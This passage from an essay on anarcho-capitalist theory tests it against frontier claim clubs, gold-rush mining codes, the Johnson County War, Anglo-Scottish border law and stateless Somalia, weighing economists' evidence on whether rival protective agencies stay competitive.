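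The model also complicates Caplan's argument that merchants will willingly boycott thieves but will not help a cartel boycott a firm that charges low prices. In the model, a trader knows nothing about a stranger except what the judge tells him. If established merchants persuaded the judge to list an honest newcomer as a debtor, other traders would shun the newcomer for the same selfish reasons they shun a cheat. Caplan's distinction holds only where people can find out for themselves why someone is on the list, or can consult another judge.

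Milgrom and colleagues also suggest why a state might absorb such a system without conquering anyone. Once a court can seize a debtor's property, traders no longer need to pay to check every partner's record. In the demanding example, that fee is a third of the profit on every deal. Taxes would offset part of the saving. Edwards and Ogilvie's research casts doubt on whether events in Champagne followed this order, because the counts' courts were enforcing contracts long before any supposed handover.

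The historical fairs were closer to a market in adjudication under a single ruler. Merchants could choose among courts, but a new court needed a grant from the count, and when the French crown under Philip IV turned on the merchants, no court in Champagne could protect them. They could still trade at European markets he did not control.

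## Claim associations, mining camps and cattlemen on the American frontier

On the nineteenth-century American frontier, the federal government owned most of the land but often took years to survey it and offer it for sale. Farmers, miners and ranchers moved in first. Most had no title to the ground they used, and many were legally trespassers. They formed associations to protect one another's houses, diggings and herds.

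The economists Terry Anderson and P. J. Hill treated these associations as a test of anarcho-capitalism. In a 1979 article, republished by Mises Daily as *The Not So Wild, Wild West*, they took several propositions from Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, including that private agencies would keep order, that they would find cheaper ways than war to settle disputes, and that no large criminal organisation would come to dominate. They concluded that the West between 1830 and 1900 was mostly orderly. However, they admitted that government agencies were "always lurking in the background", and they studied peace-keeping only among the white population. Their 2004 book of the same name, which grew out of the article, also covers wildlife and irrigation companies.

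### How a claim association worked

By 1836 more than 10,000 squatters, or settlers without title, had moved into Iowa, according to *Squatter Constitutions*. The government held its first land auctions there two years later. Land went to the highest bidder above a minimum of $1.25 an acre, so a stranger could buy a farm that someone else had cleared and fenced. To prevent this, settlers in nearly every community formed a claim association, or claim club, usually one per township.

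Settlers in Johnson County, Iowa, founded the best-known claim club in March 1839. The members elected a president, a clerk, seven judges and two marshals. Any five judges could hear a claim dispute. Both parties paid a deposit towards the costs, and the court could find against anyone who refused. The members also promised not to trade or associate with anyone who ignored a settler's claim.

The club was a buyers' cartel as well as a protective agency. On auction day its members went to the sale together, and one man bid the minimum for each registered claim on behalf of its holder while the others stood by to discourage higher bids. If a cleared farm of 160 acres would have fetched $4 an acre in open bidding, the settler paid the minimum of $200 instead of $640, and the Treasury lost the difference.

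The Iowa clubs' bidding cartel held together because a member who bid on a neighbour's claim could expect someone to bid on his. Cowen argued that agencies able to punish outlaws could use the same power to collude. The Iowa clubs did both, threatening people who seized a settler's claim as well as outsiders who bid lawfully for public land.

Anderson and Hill wrote that the clubs provided protection and justice without apparent violence. According to a local history on IAGenWeb, though, if a man tried to take over a member's claim, the club would drive him off and might burn his cabin. Quiet auctions are consistent with both accounts, because people who believed the clubs' threats would seldom have challenged them.

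### Did the clubs protect settlers or speculators?

The clubs claimed to defend honest farmers against speculators. In a 1958 article, the historian Allan Bogue argued that they often served speculators too, because members used them to hold more land than they could farm and to sell claims at a profit. Iowa custom protected claims of up to 320 acres, while federal laws on squatters' rights typically gave a settler 160, according to *Change in Private Property Institutions*. A member could therefore sell half of his claim to a newcomer before the auction, even though he didn't own the land.

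Another local history on IAGenWeb describes this happening. The settlers' agreed rules gave no right to trade in claims, but the idea spread that a man could buy as many as he liked, although he could make only one. Some men who had signed the rules joined in the buying, and a few people with money held many claims at very high prices. A newcomer who took one of these claims would have been following the rules, but the men likely to enforce the rules against him were profiting from breaking them.

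Outside investors could also help squatters. *History of Public Land Law Development* describes settlers' fear of the well-dressed strangers at the Burlington sale, but notes that many squatters lacked the money to buy their claims and that some of the strangers had come to lend it.

Anderson and Hill cite differences between the clubs' constitutions as evidence that people could choose the rules they preferred. But a settler could not normally join the next township's club without giving up his farm. The clubs were closer to Nozick's second outcome, in which each agency dominates its own area, than to Iceland's early chieftaincies, where followers of different chieftains lived side by side.

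### From shared gravel to private claims

James Marshall found gold in California on 24 January 1848, nine days before Mexico ceded the territory to the United States. On 12 February the American military governor, Colonel Richard Mason, abolished the Mexican rules for acquiring mines without replacing them. Congress did not give miners a legal right to the gold until 1866. Mason could not have policed the diggings in any case, since his soldiers earned $7 a month and many deserted to look for gold.

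In 1848 miners usually worked in groups of two to four, sharing a cradle, a wooden box rocked to wash gold out of gravel. They divided the gold equally, but a man kept any nugget over half an ounce that he found before it went into the cradle. Umbeck (1977), in *The California Gold Rush*, suggests that they allowed this because nuggets were easy to hide and watching one another would have taken too much effort. He found no agreement from 1848 that gave an individual the exclusive right to a piece of ground. When a place became crowded, groups moved upstream.

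By the end of 1849 California had about 107,000 people, and moving on was harder. Umbeck's theory is that people agree on property rights when the land becomes valuable enough to justify the effort of negotiating and enforcing them. On a hypothetical gravel bar, each of *n* miners finds 20 − *n* dollars' worth of gold a day and could earn $8 a day elsewhere. Newcomers will keep arriving until there are twelve miners earning $8 each, no more than they could earn elsewhere. With only six miners, each would find $14, and together they would earn $36 a day more than they could elsewhere. A rule keeping the other six out is worth having if it costs less than $36 a day to maintain.

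Miners usually called a meeting after a quarrel over boundaries. They elected a chairman, marked out a district that might be a few miles across, and voted on rules by simple majority. The rules at Jackass Gulch in 1849 were typical. A man could hold one claim of up to 100 feet square by working it, and could buy others with a witnessed bill of sale. Five jurors settled disputes. Once there was enough water to wash gravel, a miner who stayed away for five days without a good excuse lost his claim.

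Karen Clay and Gavin Wright collected 52 codes from 1850 to 1852. Their chapter in Cole and Ostrom (2012), *Property in Land and Other Resources*, counts the rules in them:

| Rule | Codes containing it (of 52) |
|---|---|
| Limit on the size of a claim | 52 |
| Limit on the number of claims a miner could hold by working them | 47 |
| Duty to work the claim | 42 |
| Permission to sell or transfer a claim | 36 |
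| Procedure for settling disputes | 24 |
| Extra claim or other bonus for discovery | 10 |
| Restrictions on foreign miners | 8 |

The miners handled enforcement themselves. A meeting could appoint any man in the camp to carry out a verdict, and camps punished people by fining, flogging or banishing them. The miners of one district voted that any lawyer who practised there would receive 20 to 50 lashes and be banished for ever.

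### Did miners divide the ground by force?

Umbeck thought the threat of violence lay behind these orderly votes. He saw majority voting as a substitute for fighting, because if miners were about equally good at shooting one another, the larger side would win a battle. *Might makes rights* (Umbeck 1981) developed this idea into a theory of how people first divide property. In this theory, no miner would accept a smaller share than he could expect to take by force, so a stable rule had to give each man at least that much.

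On uniform ground, miners of equal strength would get equal claims. On richer ground, claims would be smaller because rivals would fight harder for each foot. If a man could defend $600 worth of ground, he could keep 60 feet where each foot was worth $10, but only 30 feet where each was worth $20.

The 1856 rules of the Kelsey district fit this prediction. A claim measured 150 feet by 60 on ground that miners had already worked, but 100 by 50 in a newly discovered ravine, where more gold was likely to remain. Umbeck also quotes a miner's account of a rich river bar where the first arrivals had taken large claims. Newcomers who outnumbered them called a meeting and voted to cut every claim to 40 feet, and the first arrivals could not prevent it.

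But the same miner says that the meeting then let men choose claims in the order in which they had arrived, which an evenly armed majority had no need to do. Bonuses for discoverers are also hard to explain by force alone, since finding gold gave a man no advantage in a fight. Some economists attribute the codes to shared ideas of fairness, such as first come, first served. Fairness and equal strength would both lead to equal shares, so we can't tell the two explanations apart from claim sizes alone. Custom probably mattered too. Clay and Wright cite the legal historian Andrea McDowell's finding that miners at first thought of a claim as a hole with someone's tools in it, and only later as an area of land.

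### How secure was a claim?

Umbeck believed the camps had created secure property rights. Miners spent large sums on ditches and sluices that might not pay for months or years, and some claims sold for thousands of dollars. After Congress offered miners full legal title in 1866, hardly anyone applied. The government had granted only four titles by 1867, and California's gold output stayed at $17–18 million a year. Umbeck thought few miners applied because a federal title added too little to be worth its cost.

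Clay and Wright (2004) disagreed in *Order Without Law*, arguing that the codes gave as much attention to the rights of claim jumpers, who took over claims they considered abandoned, as to the rights of holders, and that the result was "chronic insecurity and litigation". Only a few places held a fortune, and miners dug in one spot while looking for a better one. A miner at a meeting might soon want to take over someone else's claim, so he had reason to vote for rules that let him.

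In their later chapter they report that claim jumping was the most common way to acquire a claim. A holder who returned from an illness had to prove that he had obeyed the work rules, and his district could change those rules while he was away. In December 1850 the miners of Gold Mountain allowed people to hold claims without working them until April. A year later, a holder could forfeit his claim for failing to record it by the previous October.

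Clay and Wright are more persuasive about the typical small claim in the early years, because Umbeck's evidence concerns the claims most worth buying or improving, and much of it comes from a later period. But both sides think the codes controlled violence well enough for miners to spend most of their energy on mining, which is the point that matters most for protective agencies.

Mining companies also settled disputes over flooding peacefully. Their dams, built to expose riverbeds, often flooded the people upstream, but Kanazawa, in *Efficiency and/or Fairness*, found little evidence that the victims tore the dams down. In July 1851, companies on the Mokelumne River arranged for two elected arbitrators, with a jury if necessary. Later that month, miners on the American River made any company that flooded an earlier claim liable for damages. Friedman's argument that fighting is bad for business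 applies well here, because each company included several armed men and fighting would have interrupted the work. By then, however, California was a state, and its Civil Practice Act of 1851 let judges decide mining cases by the customs of the camp.

Kanazawa also shows that larger teams of miners soon became more efficient than smaller ones. Miners responded by pooling claims or buying more of them, but the camps did not need to merge for this. Anderson and Hill describe districts splitting instead. If most of the miners in one area wanted different rules, they met, named a new district and told the old one afterwards.

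### Were the camps competing agencies?

The right to split off kept districts small and gave an unhappy group some power, though an individual who lost a vote had less. Clay and Wright point out that the codes bound everyone in a district, including people who arrived after the vote, so they were not contracts. Each camp was closer to a tiny government than to a company with subscribers. Anderson and Hill acknowledged that a private agency becomes a government if people accept it as the legitimate user of force, and that the camps had no private courts where a man could pay for arbitration.

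Their best example of overlapping courts comes from Colorado. In 1860 miners' courts, people's courts, a self-declared provisional government and the authorities of Kansas Territory all claimed jurisdiction. People took their cases to whichever they preferred, and the courts recognised one another's judgments and handed over criminals. The arrangement lasted two years, until Congress organised a territorial government, and crime was reportedly much lower than in the two years that followed. This is close to what Friedman predicted. But the claim rests on a book that J. H. Beadle, an admirer of the pioneers, published in 1882, and the arrangement did not last long enough to show whether the four authorities would have stayed separate.

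Wagon trains were easier to leave, and a dissatisfied traveller could often join another group. Anderson and Hill describe the Boone County Company, whose eight members split into groups of five and three on the way to California. The five wanted $75 because a passenger with two mules and a horse had left with the other three. Each side chose one arbitrator, those two chose a third, and the panel awarded nothing. Anderson and Hill note that wagon trains broke up too soon for anyone to organise them into a lasting power.

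### Violence on the frontier

Anderson and Hill's best-known evidence of order is the historian Robert Dykstra's count of 45 homicides in five Kansas cattle towns between 1870 and 1885, an average of 1.5 per town in each cattle-trading season. This is far fewer than films suggest, but the towns were small. In a town of 1,500 people, 1.5 killings a year is a rate of 100 per 100,000, about ten times the figure Friedman calculated for Iceland's civil wars. Counting the cowboys passing through would lower the rate, though probably not to an ordinary level.

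Historians have calculated similar homicide rates for mining towns. In *Gunfighters, Highwaymen, and Vigilantes* (1984), Roger McGrath estimated 116 homicides a year per 100,000 people in Bodie, California, around 1880. He also found that robbery and burglary were uncommon, and that most of the dead were young men who had chosen to fight. These findings are more consistent with Anderson and Hill's claim that property was safe than with their claim that life was. However, Bodie and the cattle towns had sheriffs or marshals, so their homicide rates are weak evidence about places without a government.

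Sometimes private enforcers fought each other. In Shelby County, in the Republic of Texas, settlers formed a group called the Regulators in about 1839 to stop a gang of horse thieves and forgers, who became known as the Moderators. Criminals soon joined the Regulators too, and most of the county took sides. Eighteen men died before President Sam Houston sent in the militia in 1844. Fighting was expensive for both groups, as Friedman would expect, but in five years neither group won and they did not agree on an arbitrator.

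Vigilance committees, groups of citizens who arrested and punished suspects without legal authority, usually appeared after a government had arrived. The largest, in San Francisco in 1856, had more than 8,000 members. Anderson and Hill report two murders in the city during its three months of activity, compared with more than a hundred in the previous six months. They see the committees as competition for bad governments. The historian Richard Maxwell Brown saw the San Francisco committee as an attack by merchants on the city's Irish Catholic political machine. The committee hanged four men and expelled others, and the party that grew out of it governed the city for about a decade.

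The camps were also less peaceful for people the majority wanted to exclude. Miners drove many Mexicans, Chileans and Chinese from their claims. In April 1850 the state legislature imposed a licence fee of $20 a month on foreign miners, almost three times a soldier's pay. Merchants objected because they were losing customers. The legislature repealed the fee the next year, then brought it back in 1852 at $3 a month.

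Native Americans suffered most. The historian Benjamin Madley estimates that settlers, vigilantes, state militia and federal soldiers killed between about 9,500 and 16,000 Native people in California from 1846 to 1873. Anderson and Hill attribute the long conflict to the lack of any shared idea of who owned what, and set it aside. But it matters when assessing the associations, because much of the land they divided had belonged to Native people. One Iowa club's preamble said that citizens settled on land as soon as the government had extinguished the Indian title. The clubs could rely on mutual restraint among neighbours partly because the federal government had already removed the people most likely to dispute their claims.

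### Cattlemen and the Johnson County War

Ranchers grazed cattle on public land by custom, and an owner had no title to keep others off his range. Because herds mixed, ranchers held joint roundups each spring and branded each calf with its mother's brand. By 1868, small groups of owners had begun forming protective associations. The associations hired stock detectives to catch rustlers, and some detectives killed the men they caught. Anderson and Hill found no record of hired gunmen joining together to sell protection and prey on the public, which they took as evidence that larger groups of enforcers had little advantage over smaller ones.

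In Wyoming the employers became the dominant power. In 1884 the legislature put the Wyoming Stock Growers Association, which large ranchers dominated, in charge of the roundups. It also let the association sell mavericks, unbranded cattle with no identifiable owner, and keep the proceeds. Members refused to hire cowboys who owned cattle because they suspected them of branding other people's calves. A small owner shut out of the roundup had no safe way to claim his own calves. Cowen and Sutter's hypothetical new agency faces the same problem when the established agencies refuse to arbitrate with it.

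In 1892 small cattle owners in Johnson County, Wyoming, formed their own association and announced a roundup earlier than the official one. That April about fifty men, including leading members of the older association and some two dozen hired Texans, travelled north by train with a list of people to kill. They surrounded a cabin and killed two men, one of them the foreman of the planned roundup. The county sheriff gathered more than 200 residents and besieged the invaders at a ranch. The acting governor, who sympathised with the invaders, asked President Benjamin Harrison for troops. On 13 April cavalry took the invaders into custody, saving them from probable defeat. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following year.

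Anderson and Hill say the war provides little evidence about private protection because it was mainly a conflict between state and county governments. The invaders did have the state's tacit approval, but the association had been a private body before it acquired public powers, and it used those powers against small owners who tried to organise outside it. A dominant protective agency might likewise find it easier to win over a government than to replace one.

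*High Noon On the Western Range* explains the war as a clash between two systems of property rights, rejecting the popular story of large foreign-owned companies attacking small settlers. The ranchers relied on custom and the association's rules, while federal law allowed settlers to claim and fence parts of the same range. On this view, violence broke out because each side could point to a different authority. This helps explain why the two sides could not easily compromise, but the invasion was still an act of vigilantism. Because soldiers stopped the fighting after a few days, nobody knows whether a victory for the county would have left two associations or one.

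### How the approach of government affected cooperation

Few of these arrangements operated for long without a government. According to Encyclopedia Dubuque, a claim club usually lasted a few years, until federal officials took control, though settlers kept forming new ones until about 1870. California's mining camps had two or three years before state courts began to enforce their customs, and mining districts continued under the courts. Cattlemen's associations lasted longer, and Wyoming's had the legislature's help. Iceland's chieftaincies took centuries to consolidate, so the frontier cases are too short to show whether competition would have lasted in the West.

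Expecting a government to arrive could make cooperation easier. An Iowa settler who respected his neighbours' claims for a few years would receive a permanent title at the auction, so he did not need to trust them indefinitely, and the club did not have to defend his farm afterwards. Land officers recognised the clubs, and in 1841 Congress gave squatters a general right to buy their land before others could bid on it. *Stephen J. Field and Public Land Law Development in California, 1850–1866* describes clubs in other states holding land for the first arrivals until the federal land office finished its surveys and gave them title.

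In California this broke down on farmland. Mexico had granted large estates, and after the conquest settlers and grant holders could wait years to learn whose title the government would uphold. They fought over land in the 1850s and 1860s. Clay (2005), in *Anarchy, Property Rights, and Violence*, notes that the parties could have used enforceable contracts to reduce the damage but rarely did. Squatters in Iowa had been fairly confident that the government would let them buy their land, but a California settler who signed a lease might be paying rent on land that the courts would later declare public.

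## Leeson's cases: the Anglo-Scottish border and Somalia

Peter Leeson, the economist who defended self-governance in Cato Unbound, looked for places where people, unlike Iowa's squatters, could not expect a government to arrive within a few years. Two of his cases involve rival armed groups: the sixteenth-century border between England and Scotland, where no one ruled both sides, and Somalia, whose government collapsed in 1991.

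In *Anarchy Unbound*, Leeson argues that anyone judging a stateless society should compare it with the government it had or could realistically get. Comparing it with an ideal government is what the economist Harold Demsetz called the nirvana fallacy. Leeson doesn't claim that anarchy always beats government, or that its success in one place will carry over to another.

This test measures how well people live. A stateless society could pass it even while its protective agencies were conquering one another, so passing it does not show whether competition between them lasts.

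Leeson also found it surprisingly hard to define a government. If a government is whoever holds a monopoly of force in a territory, then his own homeowners' association counts as one when the territory is just his building. If the definition also requires that the subjects never agreed to be ruled, a crime family in a neglected neighbourhood counts as a government. He considered defining government by the cost of leaving it, but could find no natural cut-off. He mostly kept the monopoly definition and used his judgement in borderline cases, including the Anglo-Scottish border and Somalia.

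### Raiding and the border law

Raiding, or reiving, was a way of life for many families on both sides of the border. The Armstrongs, Elliots and others stole cattle and horses, often twenty or thirty at a time, and cut through farmhouse doors with axes. Some took money to leave a farm alone, which is the origin of the word blackmail.

*The Laws of Lawlessness* (2014), Leeson's chapter on the border, describes a body of cross-border criminal law, the *Leges Marchiarum*, that kept this raiding from sliding into chaos. Twelve knights from each country set down an early version in 1249, and later treaties revised it. Each country divided its side into three districts called marches, with an officer called a warden over each. In outline, a victim of a cross-border theft proceeded as follows:

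1. He gave his warden a written complaint, called a bill, and the warden passed it to his counterpart across the border.
2. The other warden was supposed to bring the accused to the next day of truce, a meeting at the border where everyone had safe conduct.
3. A jury of six Englishmen and six Scots heard the case. Each warden chose the jurors from the other country.
4. If the jury upheld the bill, the thief had to pay compensation, which by the later sixteenth century was usually three times the value of the goods.
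5. If he could not pay at once, he or a relative might stay with the other side as a hostage until the family paid.

A man who broke his word risked "bawling", in which the person he had wronged denounced him at a truce day, often carrying a glove on the point of a lance. Under the rule of the "trod", victims could also lawfully chase raiders across the border within six days of the theft to recover their animals.

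The triple payment would deter a raider only if he expected to pay it more than a third of the time. A raider who stole cattle worth £30 would be £30 richer if he escaped justice. If a jury convicted him, he would pay £90 and end up £60 poorer, so he would break even with one conviction for every two escapes.

*March law (Anglo Scottish border)* gives several reasons to doubt that victims won this often. Accused men stayed away from truce days despite the penalties, and the armed reivers who did attend probably frightened complainants. The wardens also tried to keep compensation roughly equal in each direction, so lesser cases went unheard. Men who followed the trod sometimes rode into an ambush.

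### How much depended on the wardens?

The border families shared control of this system with the two crowns, which appointed the wardens who organised the truce days and could hang thieves. English border law also restricted private dealings between the two sides. It was treason to marry a Scottish woman without the warden's licence or to pay blackmail, the money farmers gave reiving families for protection.

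The Scottish crown had little choice about whom to appoint as warden. The wardenships usually went to the strongest local families. The Maxwells and Johnstones competed for the western wardenship and fought a long feud. Wardens received a salary, a share of the fines and often a share of the plunder. In April 1597 Walter Scott of Buccleuch, the crown's keeper of Liddesdale, led about 120 men into Tynedale, where English officials reported that they killed 21 people. Clan Irving's *Border Reivers* describes an English warden, Sir John Forster, who held the Middle March for almost 35 years, as no less notorious for corruption than the worst Scottish officers.

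At a truce day in July 1575, a quarrel between wardens became a battle. Forster told his Scottish counterpart, Sir John Carmichael, that an English raider had fled and could not be produced. Carmichael thought Forster was lying and told him to play fair. In the fighting that followed, the Scots killed one English knight and captured Forster. Queen Elizabeth demanded satisfaction, and the Regent of Scotland, the Earl of Morton, agreed that the Scots would return what they had taken. He then called up men with twenty days' food for an expedition to the border. The summons alone made the offenders comply.

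The border law was closer to a treaty between two weak states than to a private legal order. Leeson is right that no court had authority over both an Englishman and the Scot who had robbed him, and the arrangement resembles Greif's trading towns, each under pressure to answer for its own people. But the two governments behind the juries and hostages could send an army, though they seldom did. Borderers had little choice of protector, since most were born into a surname, or kin group.

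The system ended after Elizabeth died in March 1603 and James VI of Scotland also became king of England. Raiders treated the days before he was proclaimed as a time without law, an outbreak that Clan Irving says people called "Ill Week". James abolished the border law, and his officers hanged many reivers and shipped members of the Graham family to Ireland. The reiving families had competed for centuries without any of them absorbing the rest, but the two kingdoms, which both wanted a buffer, had helped to keep them separate.

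### Customary law in Somalia

Mohamed Siad Barre had ruled Somalia since a coup in 1969. Clan-based rebel groups overthrew him in January 1991 and then fought one another for control of the state. The faction leaders Mohamed Farah Aidid and Ali Mahdi Mohamed divided Mogadishu, the capital, between them. War and drought killed about 300,000 people. American and United Nations troops arrived in 1992 and had left by 1995 without establishing a government. The fighting then shrank to local clashes.

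Many Somalis went back to *xeer*, the customary law that rural people had never stopped using. Powell, Ford and Nowrasteh describe it in *Somalia after state collapse* (2008), drawing on the Dutch lawyer Michael van Notten. Every Somali is born into a *diya*-paying group, made up of relatives descended from the same great-grandfather. The group is named after the Arabic word for blood money because its members share one another's debts for injuries and killings.

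A thief must normally return two animals for each one he stole. A murdered man's family can claim 100 camels, and a murdered woman's family 50. If the killer cannot or will not pay, his relatives must. If a group had 400 men, every four of them would owe a camel for a man's murder, so they have a strong reason to restrain a violent cousin. They can also publicly disown him, and he must then find another group to sponsor him or leave the clan.

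Clan elders judge disputes, and those whose rulings offend local custom stop receiving cases. When the parties belong to different clans, their elders negotiate. If they can't agree, they appoint an elder from a third clan. If the loser refuses to comply, the elders can call on all the clan's men to enforce the verdict.

A Somali adult can join another group that will accept him or found his own. In Somalia's populous south, according to the anthropologist Catherine Besteman, people changed clans quickly and often, for protection, marriage, land or work. Clans had no neat borders. In principle, this system was more open than medieval Iceland's, where a farmer could change chieftains but the law limited the number of chieftaincies.

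In practice the choice was least useful to the people who most needed protection. Many of the farmers along the southern rivers were Bantu, whom other Somalis often regarded as inferior. Rival warlords fought over their land and took it, as Barre's allies had done. Because enforcement depended on how many armed men a clan could raise, a weak group could win its case and still not be paid.

Besides the elders, there were men who sold protection or imposed it. Militias guarded businesses, ports, markets and trade convoys for a fee, while faction leaders charged travellers at roadblocks. A 2005 magazine report put taxes to local strongmen at no more than about 5 per cent and security at another 5 per cent, with higher costs in Mogadishu.

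Livestock traders managed well under these conditions. Leeson (2007), in *Better off stateless*, describes brokers who certify that an animal is not stolen and are liable if it is. Their fees did not rise between 1988 and 1998, so theft probably had not become more common. Sales at Garissa, a Kenyan market for Somali cattle, rose from under 25,000 animals in 1989 to more than 100,000 in 1998. In a 1998 survey of 84 rural traders, which Powell and colleagues cite, only 13 per cent thought security had worsened since 1990. However, the survey could not include people whom violence had driven out of the trade.

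### Did Somalis live better without a government?

Leeson compared Somalia's last five years under Barre, 1985 to 1990, with 2000 to 2005, using all 18 development indicators for which he could find figures from both periods. By his count, 14 improved, two got worse, one stayed the same and one was unclear. Powell and colleagues report his count of improvements as 13. The table gives ten of the indicators.

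| Indicator | 1985–1990 | 2000–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 46.0 | 48.5 |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 152 | 115 |
| Maternal deaths per 100,000 births | 1,600 | 1,100 |
| Living on less than $1 a day | 60% | 43.2% |
| Access to a health facility | 28% | 54.8% |
| Access to water | 29% | 29% |
| Telephones per 1,000 people | 1.9 | 14.9 |
| Adult literacy | 24% | 19.2% |
| School enrolment | 12.9% | 7.5% |
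| Income per head, adjusted for prices | $836 | $600 |

Leeson classed the change in income as unclear because he thought the earlier figure was inflated. Factory managers under Barre probably exaggerated their output, much of the country's production was military, and foreign aid made up 58 per cent of national income in the mid-1980s, compared with 9 per cent later. He blamed the fall in literacy and schooling on the loss of aid, which had paid for nearly all education.

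Powell and colleagues examined how Somalia's rank had changed among 42 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, with 1 being the best. They had 13 measures for 2005 and figures from before the collapse for seven of them.

| Measure | Rank in 1990 | Rank in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone lines | 29 | 8 |
| Death rate | 37 | 17 |
| Life expectancy | 37 | 18 |
| Tuberculosis cases | 40 | 31 |
| Infant mortality | 32 | 38 |
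| Diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus vaccination | 38 | 41 |
| Measles vaccination | 38 | 42 |

Somalia's relative standing rose on four measures and fell on three, although its vaccination rates improved in absolute terms. The results were much the same in a comparison with only the 17 countries that had been at peace since 1980. Somalia also improved more on five of the seven measures than the average of five African countries that had fought wars at about the same time but kept their states.

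### What the figures can bear

The most serious objection is to the starting point of Leeson's comparison. Barre's government spent about 90 per cent of its budget on the military and administration and less than 1 per cent of national income on economic and social services. It was also fighting a civil war in the north from 1988, so Leeson's "before" period includes the state's collapse. Leeson accepts that a limited, competent government might do better than statelessness, but doubts that Somalia could have got one.

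His comparison with the neighbouring countries gives some evidence against this. Ethiopia also overthrew a brutal dictatorship in 1991, but another government replaced it. By Leeson's figures, Ethiopia then improved more than Somalia in life expectancy (9 per cent against 5.4), infant mortality (28.5 against 24.4) and access to sanitation. Kenya and Djibouti did worse than Somalia on the first two. The comparison suggests that removing a predatory ruler helped, but not that the gains depended on having no state afterwards. The economist Dani Rodrik made a similar point in reply to Leeson in Cato Unbound. He called it the "flip side of the Nirvana fallacy" to assume that because a perfect state is impossible, a better one is too.

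The data are also poor. Leeson reports that the share of babies with low birth weight fell from 16 per cent to 0.3 per cent, far below the rate in any rich country, so the reported fall is almost certainly an error. He finds that infant mortality fell by 24 per cent, but Powell and colleagues, using World Bank figures, find no change between 1990 and 2005. AIDS was lowering life expectancy in much of eastern and southern Africa in these years but affected Somalia far less, so Somalia would have risen in the rankings without improving. Its own life expectancy did rise, by five years on the World Bank's figures.

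Remittances are harder to dismiss as an explanation for Somalia's improvement. Somalis overseas were sending home between $500 million and $1 billion a year. With a population of perhaps 8 million, that is $60 to $125 per person, while Leeson puts average income at $226 at market exchange rates. He replies that remittances grew partly because the state had collapsed, since Barre had outlawed an earlier system for sending them. However, many of the senders had left because of the war. Powell and colleagues note that on six measures Somalia improved more than the average of four other countries with large remittances. But three of the four (Nigeria, Sudan and Uganda) had far more people than Somalia, so they received less per person.

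Regional differences matter most for the question of rival enforcers. Two northern regions, Somaliland and Puntland, had set up governments, and the national averages include them. Leeson could break down only five indicators by region, and the results were mixed. Somaliland had better access to water than the country as a whole (45 per cent against 29) but more maternal deaths. Leeson, like Powell and colleagues, treats both regions as nearly stateless because they collected little tax and most people still used customary law. The evidence therefore cannot show how much of the improvement happened in places without any government.

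Even if all the gains are real, Stergios Skaperdas, one of the two economists who modelled competing lords, doubts that such an order can last. In *Peter T. Leeson, Anarchy unbound* (2014), a review of Leeson's book, he draws on that model to argue that organised men with guns tend to take over small self-governing groups. He adds that some of the harm fell on Somalia's neighbours. Almost 2.5 million Somalis, about a quarter of the population, were refugees or displaced within the country, and Somali pirates had disrupted shipping for over a decade.

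### How the Islamic courts took Mogadishu

Events in Mogadishu gave Skaperdas's argument some support. Merchants there had to pay many armed groups. If a lorry passed ten roadblocks and the gunmen at each took 5 per cent of the remaining cargo, the merchant would arrive with only about 60 per cent of his goods. One protector who controlled the whole road could take 20 per cent, leave the merchant better off, and attract more traffic. Olson preferred a stationary bandit to roving ones for this reason, and it also gives customers a reason to want consolidation.

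In 1999 leading businessmen in Mogadishu stopped paying the warlords. They hired many of the warlords' gunmen and placed them under local Islamic courts, most of which served a single sub-clan. The courts judged disputes, jailed thieves and sent out militias that the businessmen paid for. This looks like a success for competition, because unhappy clients moved their money to a better protector and new enforcers entered the market.

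The courts then joined forces. Early in 2006, several warlords formed an alliance with American support, saying they would fight terrorism. The courts' combined militias defeated them, took Mogadishu in June and spread across much of southern Somalia. Residents reported that roadblocks disappeared and the streets became safer. Powell and colleagues write that the courts had become a "defacto government" in some areas.

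Leeson blames renewed violence mainly on outsiders. He notes that the three worst disruptions of the stateless period came when people tried hardest to restore a central government. In his account, each attempt upset a delicate balance of power between the factions, which feared what their rivals would do with a government. That fear helps to explain the hostility to the Transitional Federal Government, which Somali politicians had formed abroad in 2004 with international backing. But the courts had beaten their rivals in the city six months before foreign troops drove the courts out, using a militia that began as a private service. Their victory was consolidation from within, though not a pure case, because the warlords had received American money.

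Ethiopia, which feared an Islamist government next door, invaded in December 2006. It defeated the courts within weeks and installed the Transitional Federal Government in Mogadishu. Nobody can know whether the courts would have held together, split along clan lines or become an ordinary state.

### Al-Shabaab and its rivals

The courts' most militant armed wing, al-Shabaab, survived and led much of the fighting against the Ethiopians, who withdrew in January 2009. By 2010 it ruled most of southern and central Somalia. That December it absorbed Hizbul Islam, an Islamist rival it had already defeated in battle. Al-Shabaab appointed governors, taxed farms and trade, ran its own courts and punished people who refused to pay. Adults in much of the south, who had once been able to change their protector, could now be killed for leaving.

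African Union troops, who had been in Mogadishu since 2007, prevented a complete takeover. Al-Shabaab pulled its main forces out of the capital in 2011 and lost the port of Kismayo in 2012, the year Somalia gained an internationally recognised federal government. But al-Shabaab kept much of the countryside and went on taxing businesses and hearing disputes even in areas the government controlled. Clan militias rose against it in central Somalia in 2022 and helped the army recapture many towns, but al-Shabaab retook several of them in 2025.

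At the start of 2026 Somalia therefore still had several rival enforcers. The federal government depended on foreign troops, and Puntland and Jubaland, regional states with their own forces, were openly at odds with it. Clan militias and al-Shabaab also held territory, and elders still settled many disputes. No group had won after 35 years, which counts against any claim that one agency must quickly absorb the rest. The competition also differed from the kind Friedman had in mind, since the strongest groups mostly competed for land, as Konrad and Skaperdas's lords do, and several lasted because foreign governments paid for them or fought beside them.

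### How Somaliland's clans formed a government

Somaliland, in the north-west, declared independence in May 1991. It too had clan militias, which fought one another in 1992 and again from 1994 to 1996. Between these wars, in 1993, about 150 clan elders met for several months in the town of Borama. They chose a president and created a parliament whose upper house consisted of elders. The new government borrowed money from merchants and brought many of the militias into a national army. Voters approved a constitution in 2001, and Somaliland has since changed presidents through competitive elections.

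Powell and colleagues use Borama as evidence that a large city can prosper without a national government, citing its 95 teashops, 69 wholesale stores and private university. Borama is a strange choice, because elders met there to found a government. In 2005 that government raised only $24.7 million in taxes and spent about 36 per cent of its budget on security. Its presence was light, but it had an army and a common political authority, which southern Somalia lacked. Van Notten's account of customary law also comes mainly from this region, so it may describe a more peaceful order than the south's.

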